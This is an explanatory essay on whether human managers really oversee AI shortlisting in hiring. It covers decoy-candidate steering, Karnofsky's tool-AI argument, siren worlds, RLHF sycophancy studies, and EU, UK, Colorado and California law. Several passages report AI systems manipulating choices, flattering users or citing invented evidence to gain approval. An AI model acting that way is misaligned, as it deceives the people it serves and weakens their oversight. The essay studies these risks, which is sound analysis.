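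The decision-maker gets 5.75 on average, but would get 6 if she let the adviser choose. He distorts his advice because she can reject it. In hiring, a recruiter might leave out an excellent applicant with an odd career because the manager would probably turn the applicant down. Letting the recruiter or the software decide would help only if they would choose the applicant the manager wants, and a platform that earns more from some hires than from others may not.

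### Steering a choice with an inferior candidate

A filter can also influence the manager through the other people it puts on the list. Suppose three nurses apply for a job. Nurse A has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, nurse B has six and three, and nurse C has two and five. C is worse than A on both counts, so adding C to the list shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. The *attraction effect* is people's tendency to choose A more often when C is included.

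Valkanova reviews the evidence for this effect in hiring. Highhouse found it in a 1996 experiment in which participants chose among three candidates based on their interview behaviour and past work, and a 1999 study found it even when participants watched videos of the candidates and saw no numbers. In 2014, other researchers failed to replicate the effect in other settings, though its discoverers replied that it reappears when experiments keep the main features of the original design. It also depends on how the inferior option compares with the others. The effect is probably weaker on a real shortlist, where five people differ in many ways.

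Valkanova also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters, using candidates like these nurses. Both models showed the effect, though GPT-4 showed no clear sign of it for one of the six jobs in the main test. Warning the models about the effect did not remove it. An employer that asks another AI to check a shortlist may therefore find that it has the same weakness. Applicants could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

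A filter that picked the shortlist to get A chosen could add C without removing B or giving false information about anyone. The manager would see three real applicants and choose freely among them.

### Whether an AI that only presents options is safe

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI would be much safer if it presented options instead of acting on them. He made the argument in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

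Karnofsky calls such a system a tool. It calculates which action would score highest on some measure and explains the result to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. He argues that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by displaying its results. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool asked to prevent human suffering. The tool might offer two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases, and a human could easily choose between them.

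Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the danger is in how the system selects and explains its options. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, so its suggestions depend on its search method as well as the user's wishes. A system that suggests new medicines or strategies would have to search far more possibilities. It might propose a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cure for cancer, and no human could verify that the resulting protein would work.

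Asking for plans that people understand doesn't solve the problem, because the system then needs some measure of a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The system only gave an answer, but it chose that answer for its effect on the patient.

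How well Karnofsky's argument works depends on what the system's score measures. It works well for a map that scores routes by travel time, because misleading the driver doesn't make a route any faster, but badly for a system that scores options by whether people accept them, because misleading people can raise that score. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he hasn't worked out exactly what we gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

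Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he once considered the difference between tools and agents a likely reason experts seemed unworried. He came to believe that no field had the relevant expertise. He changed his mind about the experts, which doesn't settle whether his distinction was sound.

### How long searches find misleading options

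A system can offer misleading options without intending to deceive. In a thought experiment about "siren worlds", an AI designs possible futures and people inspect them before approving one. A malicious AI could design a future that looks wonderful wherever people are likely to look, and hide terrible suffering elsewhere in it. If such futures are possible, a long enough search for the most appealing one could find them even without a malicious AI. The search might also find "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberately hidden evil but look far better than they are.

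A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each option's *apparent merit* is its true merit plus an error. True merit and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system searches a number of options and picks the one with the highest apparent merit.

On average, half of the winner's apparent merit is error, however long the search. The best-looking of 200 options has an apparent merit of about 3.88, of which 1.94 is true merit and 1.94 is error. The best-looking of a million has 6.88, also split equally. After the longer search, the score overstates the winner's merit by more, but the winner is also a better option. When the score is less accurate, error makes up more of the apparent merit. For a filter with a validity of 0.4, as in the two-stage model, it makes up 84% of the top applicant's score.

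The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The errors in the last column of this table have the same standard deviation as before but come from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

| Options searched | Winner's true merit with normal errors | Winner's true merit with heavy-tailed errors |
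|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

If the errors in estimating the options' merit are heavy-tailed, the top-scoring option out of a million is barely better than a random pick. Almost every option that looks extraordinary does so because of a huge error, and the size of that error is unrelated to the option's true merit. The person choosing would see an apparently superb option and have no obvious reason to reject it.

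This is less worrying for an employer with 200 real applicants than for someone using an AI that can generate and compare a million plans. Nobody knows in general how heavy the tails are, but they are probably heavier when some options can exploit a weakness in how people judge them. One suggested remedy is to search fewer options or take the first one that is good enough. In the table, searching 200 options works much better than searching 10,000 when errors are heavy-tailed, but worse when they are normal. So a shorter search gives worse results unless large errors are a serious risk.

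### Training models for human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will favour. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preferences in the training data can lead to such sycophancy.

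*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF also teaches models to mislead people. The experiment had two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one.

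After RLHF, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. With one of the two training set-ups for the story task, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Some story answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests the students wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The model that scored the answers never saw the stories. Training could therefore reward a convincing argument but not a correct answer.

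They reran one of the two story-task set-ups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer improved its score at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain a model on the programming task, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

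The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It still suggests what can happen when neither the model nor whoever scores it can check which answer is right. A filter trained on managers' approval of its shortlists would be partly in this position, because the managers can't see whom it left out.

Developers can also train for persuasion deliberately. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a method in which one model produces several answers and a second model selects the best, which is a small search for appealing options. The paper also describes a study of political persuasion with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, and concludes that a model's design and training matter more than its size alone.

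More recent evidence suggests that people are still easier to persuade of correct answers than of wrong ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant talked with participants who weren't told whether their answers were right. It persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. In a version with written hints and feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful ones hardly changed. This is encouraging, but a hiring manager gets much less feedback.

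### Competing proposers, critics and outside options

Adding a competitor can limit a proposer that has its own aims. Suppose a second committee wants to spend as little as possible. If the first proposes 7.9, the second can propose 0.2, which is slightly closer to the voter's ideal of 4. The first then has to make a more moderate offer, and they continue until both offer about 4. But if both committees want to spend more, neither gains by offering less, and the voter still gets almost 8. Romer and Rosenthal leave open how much power an agenda setter would keep under imperfect competition.

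An employer could similarly get shortlists from two systems, but this helps little if both vendors earn the same fee for a quick hire. Two copies of one model may also make the same errors. Competition works best when the systems have different aims, or when each gains only if the manager chooses its candidate.

The manager could also use an independent critic who gains nothing from the manager's approval. The critic can check an applicant's references or look for a weaker candidate who makes another look good. Asking the filter to reconsider is less informative. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may treat a question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If the filter changes the shortlist after being questioned, the manager can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or only changed its answer because it was questioned.

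Che and colleagues propose a different role for a third party, who would decide in the decision-maker's place. In their example, this person should value rejecting both projects at no more than 5. He would then accept an honest recommendation of either project, so the adviser would have no reason to pander. A stricter critic could make the pandering worse.

The manager can also add candidates from outside the shortlist, such as someone a colleague recommends or someone drawn at random from the rejected applicants. The draw needs to happen outside the system, or the system could influence that choice too. When the options are AI-generated plans, people or a different system can suggest alternatives.

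An outside option can help even if nobody chooses it. If the voter could also choose a budget of 3, the committee could get only about 5 instead of almost 8. A strong internal candidate might have a large effect, but a random applicant would usually be too weak to matter much. This works because the voter can judge the options herself. In Che and colleagues' example, the decision-maker relies on an adviser, and raising the value of her alternative from 5 to 5.2 lowers her average result from 6 to 5.75 because the adviser starts to pander.

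## What the law accepts as human involvement

An employer may have a legal reason to call its manager an overseer. Several laws impose extra duties when software makes decisions about people, and some of those duties do not apply if a human was sufficiently involved. The EU, the UK, Colorado and California each define sufficient involvement differently.

In the running example, the manager hires one applicant, interviews and rejects four more, and never sees the other 195. A human rejected the four in the ordinary sense, and most of these laws would probably count those rejections as human decisions. It is less clear whether the other 195 rejections would count.

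### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, once seemed not to cover companies that only produce scores. These companies could argue that their clients made the final decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was worked out, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

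The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would otherwise be unable to find out how the agency calculated their score, because the lender doesn't know and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

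Suppose a vendor scores the 200 applicants and the employer's software rejects the lowest 195. Because a low score always leads to rejection, the vendor may be making those 195 decisions under the SCHUFA reasoning, even though it hires nobody. If the employer runs the model itself, the ruling is hardly needed, because the employer's software rejects people without human involvement.

For the four interviewed applicants, the manager's own judgement mattered much more than their scores, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply to them. It could apply if she merely followed the ranking. The Court set no figure for how much reliance is "strong", and whether reliance looks strong depends on which choice we look at. In the two-stage model, a manager who uses only her own ratings hires someone other than the filter's top-ranked applicant 78% of the time, which looks like weak reliance. But she never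 hires anyone from outside the list, and that is surely what matters for the applicant ranked 140th.

It is still not entirely clear whether removing someone partway through a process counts as a decision with significant effects, one of the difficulties Binns and Veale identified. The ruling helps answer part of this question, because the Court read "decision" broadly and refused to treat the score as merely a preparatory step.

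Article 22 does allow solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities illustrated the contract exception with a company that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. That argument is weak for an employer with 200 applications, which one recruiter can read in ten hours. It is stronger at the pymetrics average of 2,404 per position, which would take about 120 hours. An employer that relies on the exception must still let rejected applicants obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

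### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of all "high-risk" systems, which include those used to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so an employer can't avoid its duties under the Act by adding a human.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on that list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task for a human's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of things like someone's performance at work. A filter that predicts how well 200 people would do a job is profiling them, so it is high-risk even if it only prepares a list for the manager and the manager interviews the last five carefully. Software that only converts CVs to a standard layout could still be exempt.

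Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

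A product that showed the manager five names and hid the rest would fit badly with Article 14, because she can't reverse the exclusion of someone she can't find. A product that ranked all 200 applications and let her open any of them would fit better, even if she never scrolled past the fifth name. Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, and for hiring systems it doesn't require them to check each result. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, however, the same article normally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

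The law can also be read more strictly, because it requires the oversight to be effective. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, a manager who can open the 195 applications but has no information about which ones deserve a second look has causal power without epistemic access. A regulator could reasonably conclude that she doesn't oversee the rejections effectively, and could then expect the product to point her to borderline or unusual cases.

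No employer has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

### The UK regulator's view of the red candidates

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since rewritten it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. UK law now generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must provide safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and get a human to intervene.

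According to the ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment, human involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Just applying the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count.

Most employers told the ICO that their managers met this standard because they reviewed scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. The evidence often contradicted this. Managers who faced many applications were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers, and some didn't intervene in those cases. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals had fully automated their rejections.

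The ICO classifies a manager's rejections as solely automated if she only glances at candidates marked red before rejecting them. Although she was trained to review every score and clicks the button herself, she is only rubber-stamping the rejections.

In the running example, the decisions about the four interviewed applicants had meaningful human involvement, but those about the 195 did not. Giving the manager a "reject all" button would not change that. The ICO writes that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". Its example of an acceptable process is a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and interview answers, can consult CVs, and decides on each person.

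That process would take away much of the time the filter saves. The ICO acknowledges that this conflicts with employers' aim of reducing human labour, and it leaves the choice to them. An employer can have someone properly consider all 200 people, or it can admit that it makes automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The second option will usually be cheaper, and it is more honest than saying that a human decided.

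The ICO also rejects the argument that people decided in advance when they configured the filter. They did that work long before a given candidate applied, so it could not change that candidate's result. The ICO does accept that employers may sometimes use software to filter on "predetermined and specific criteria". This probably covers yes-or-no requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, but not keeping only the top five applicants.

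The regulator's detailed guidance on the new rules was still a draft under consultation when the March report appeared, and the report said separate guidance on recruitment would follow. The final wording on fixed criteria could therefore be more precise, but the regulator's position on low-scoring applications that nobody reads is already clear.

### Colorado and the word "constraining"

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers tools that influence a decision without making it. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about, for example, someone's job, home or loan. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

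The word "constraining" describes a shortlist well, because a filter that sends a manager only five applicants limits her choice even if she never sees a score and forms her own opinion of all five.

The bill exempts tools used solely to organise, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. An employer might argue that its filter only routes applications, much as the UK Home Office said its visa tool only allocated them. But a related exemption, for presenting information to a human reviewer, does not cover any system whose score or ranking materially influences the outcome. A filter that removes 195 people because of their scores would surely fail that condition.

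Colorado's attorney general had to write rules to fill in the details. The Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of "minimal factor". Under the first, an output with more than a trifling effect was not minimal, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output could be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), which sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

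This choice helps the employer with the four interviewed applicants, because it can say that the manager's interviews counted for far more than the scores. It doesn't help with the applicant ranked 140th, who was rejected on her score alone.

### Evidence that the review was real

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions in a newsletter for recruiters. If software scores or ranks a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision unless the employer produces evidence to the contrary.

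An example in the rules describes a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

According to Staney, useful evidence would show that the person deciding

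- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority and the expertise to make that review, or
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The first three fit the research on anchoring fairly well. Wilson and colleagues found that recommendations can sway people who don't think they were influenced. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a score affected the person who saw it, and to want more evidence than her own assurance that it didn't. Time also matters, because a manager who spent twenty seconds on each candidate can't have formed much of a view.

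Disagreement with the software is weaker evidence, because a manager who picks names at random also disagrees with it often. An employer could also manufacture disagreement by telling managers to reject the top name now and then. A rating the manager recorded before seeing the score would be more convincing. The first version in the August notice listed such a rating as possible evidence.

The rules are less clear about scores that nobody looks at. In the August draft, the presumption also covered an output "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker", which is what happens in the running example. The adopted wording that Staney quotes refers to an output "reviewed by the Deployer", meaning the employer. Crenshaw's account of an October version also mentions only outputs that the decision-maker reviewed. This suggests that the department dropped the screening clause, although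 neither account confirms it.

If the clause is no longer in the bill, the presumption applies to the people who got the most human attention and not to those who got none. That would be odd, but it might make little practical difference. A presumption only spares the attorney general from proving influence, and influence is easy to prove for the 195. The employer's records would show that the software removed them by score and that nobody considered anything else. The bill's definition would still cover them, because it includes constraining and ranking and doesn't require that anyone saw the output.

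An employer could also respond to the presumption by hiding the scores from its managers. That would help a manager judge the five independently, but it wouldn't help the people the filter had already removed.

### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for

When a covered tool materially influences a rejection, the employer must tell the applicant within 30 days what role the tool played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer. One of its examples is an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. Under that draft, an accurate notice to the applicant ranked 140th would have to state that a score excluded her and that no human considered her application.

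She could then ask for "meaningful human review", which the bill defines more fully than most laws do. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, know enough about how the tool works, and not default to its output. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm a request within ten days and complete the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist".

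If 20 of the 195 rejected applicants asked for a review, reading their applications at three minutes each would take an hour. If all of them asked, it would take almost ten hours, nearly as long as reading the whole pool at the start. Most will probably not ask, so few employers are likely to face that.

The review may come too late, because the notice can arrive 30 days after the rejection and the review can take another 45, by which time the manager has probably hired someone. A reviewer who finds that the applicant deserved an interview can then offer little more than consideration for the next vacancy. The bill also requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rules set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

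Applicants can't count on any of this yet. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over an earlier version of the law. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. As of early December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Staney adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

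### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, sets out what counts as involvement. The human reviewer must

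1. know how to interpret and use the output,
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the manager understands the scores, she passes this test for the five people on her list. She considers their scores along with their applications and interviews, and she can hire any of them or none.

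Whether the 195 rejected applicants had human involvement depends on which decision the reviewer has to review. If it is the hire, the employer can say that a human made it after a proper analysis. If each rejection is a separate decision, these applicants had no human involvement, because nobody analysed any information about them. The second reading seems better, because the rules cover denying an opportunity as well as providing one. The word "constraining" in Colorado's law supports this reading much more directly.

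A recruiter who scrolls through all 200 scores and approves the cut would fail the second part of the test if she ignored the applications, because they are obviously relevant information. She would fail even if she had the authority to change the list.

Even if California treats the 195 rejections as automated, the applicants may get less protection than they would in Colorado. California generally requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A CV filter could qualify, though one that also predicts how long applicants will stay might not. Applicants would still get advance notice and the right to find out how the employer used their data.

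To rely on this exception, an employer needs evidence that its filter works. Range restriction makes that evidence hard to get from the people the employer shortlisted.

The rules also exclude many smaller employers. They cover only businesses that earn at least about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

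### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups objected most to the presumption. Under the October version, it applied when a decision-maker had reviewed an output and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons. He adds that the presumption penalises accurate tools and gives employers less reason to pay for human review.

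The first point is correct. A manager who never sees the scores will still sometimes hire the filter's first choice, and those hires don't show that the filter influenced her choice among the five. But the presumption is only a starting point. The employer knows what its manager read and for how long, while an applicant or the attorney general can't easily find out. It seems fair to ask the employer for that evidence, especially if the manager had to write interview notes anyway.

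Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as threshold-based eligibility checks, because they involve no discretion. This is reasonable for a tool that checks whether applicants hold a nursing licence, and the UK regulator makes a similar allowance. But the exclusion would create a large loophole if it also covered cut-offs on a score that a model had learned from data, because the model would determine who falls below the cut-off even if a person chose it.

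The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. His account of human review is less convincing because he writes that the statute requires only the training and authority, and that the draft rules go further.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, worried about the word "constraining". CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts a shift will need 40 workers. The prediction constrains a manager who assigns staff, although it doesn't evaluate any individual. Excluding such forecasts would be sensible and wouldn't change how shortlists are treated.

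The same comments also propose a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision. A manager could then paste 200 CVs into a chatbot, ask for the best five and interview only those. Because the manager kept full authority, the law would presume that the chatbot had not influenced the outcome.

Technology, banking and other groups also told the attorney general at an October hearing that the rules could conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement. The complaint about time is fair, since the department adopted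 the rules only six weeks before they were due to take effect.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. The law has weak points for applicants, since a company can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable and rejected applicants get no new right to sue.

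### The choice made and the people removed

The next table compares the laws by what they require for the two groups of applicants whom the employer turned down.

| Law | The four whom the manager interviewed and rejected | The 195 whom the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Human decision, unless she merely followed the scores | Probably solely automated; the employer needs an exception and must offer human intervention |
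| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | She must be able to disregard the filter's output | She must be able to reverse the filter's output, but nobody has to check each rejection |
| UK | Meaningful human involvement | Solely automated; the employer must provide safeguards |
| Colorado (enforcement on hold) | Presumed influence if she saw the scores; the employer can probably rebut it | Materially influenced; notice, and human review on request where commercially reasonable |
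| California (from January 2027) | Human involvement | Probably none, but applicants may have no right to opt out or appeal |

The UK regulator addresses candidates screened out by the AI most directly, because it applies its test to each candidate and treats a careful final choice as irrelevant to those who never reached that stage. Colorado's statute has a similar effect because it counts a constraint on a decision as an influence. Under the GDPR, the result rests on a ruling about loans, which courts would have to extend to shortlists. California's test fits best where a human reviews one output about one person, and an employer could still argue that the human's choice of whom to hire meets it. Oversight under the AI Act depends on the system's design, so a regulator could approve the oversight of a filter without examining any rejections.

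None of these laws makes a filter unlawful just because no human saw the people it removed. An employer can usually keep using its shortlist if it is open about the automation and offers the required safeguards. The practical risk for the employer is claiming that a human decided when its records show that nobody opened the application.

The individual remedies also depend on applicants using them. A rejected applicant may not know that she was a strong candidate, and she has little reason to contest the decision once the job has gone. Those who do ask for a review will be unusual, perhaps more confident or better informed about the law. If the employer reverses one in ten contested rejections, it can't conclude that one in ten of all its rejections was wrong. It would need to review a sample of all its rejections to estimate that, and none of these provisions specifically requires it to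 do so.
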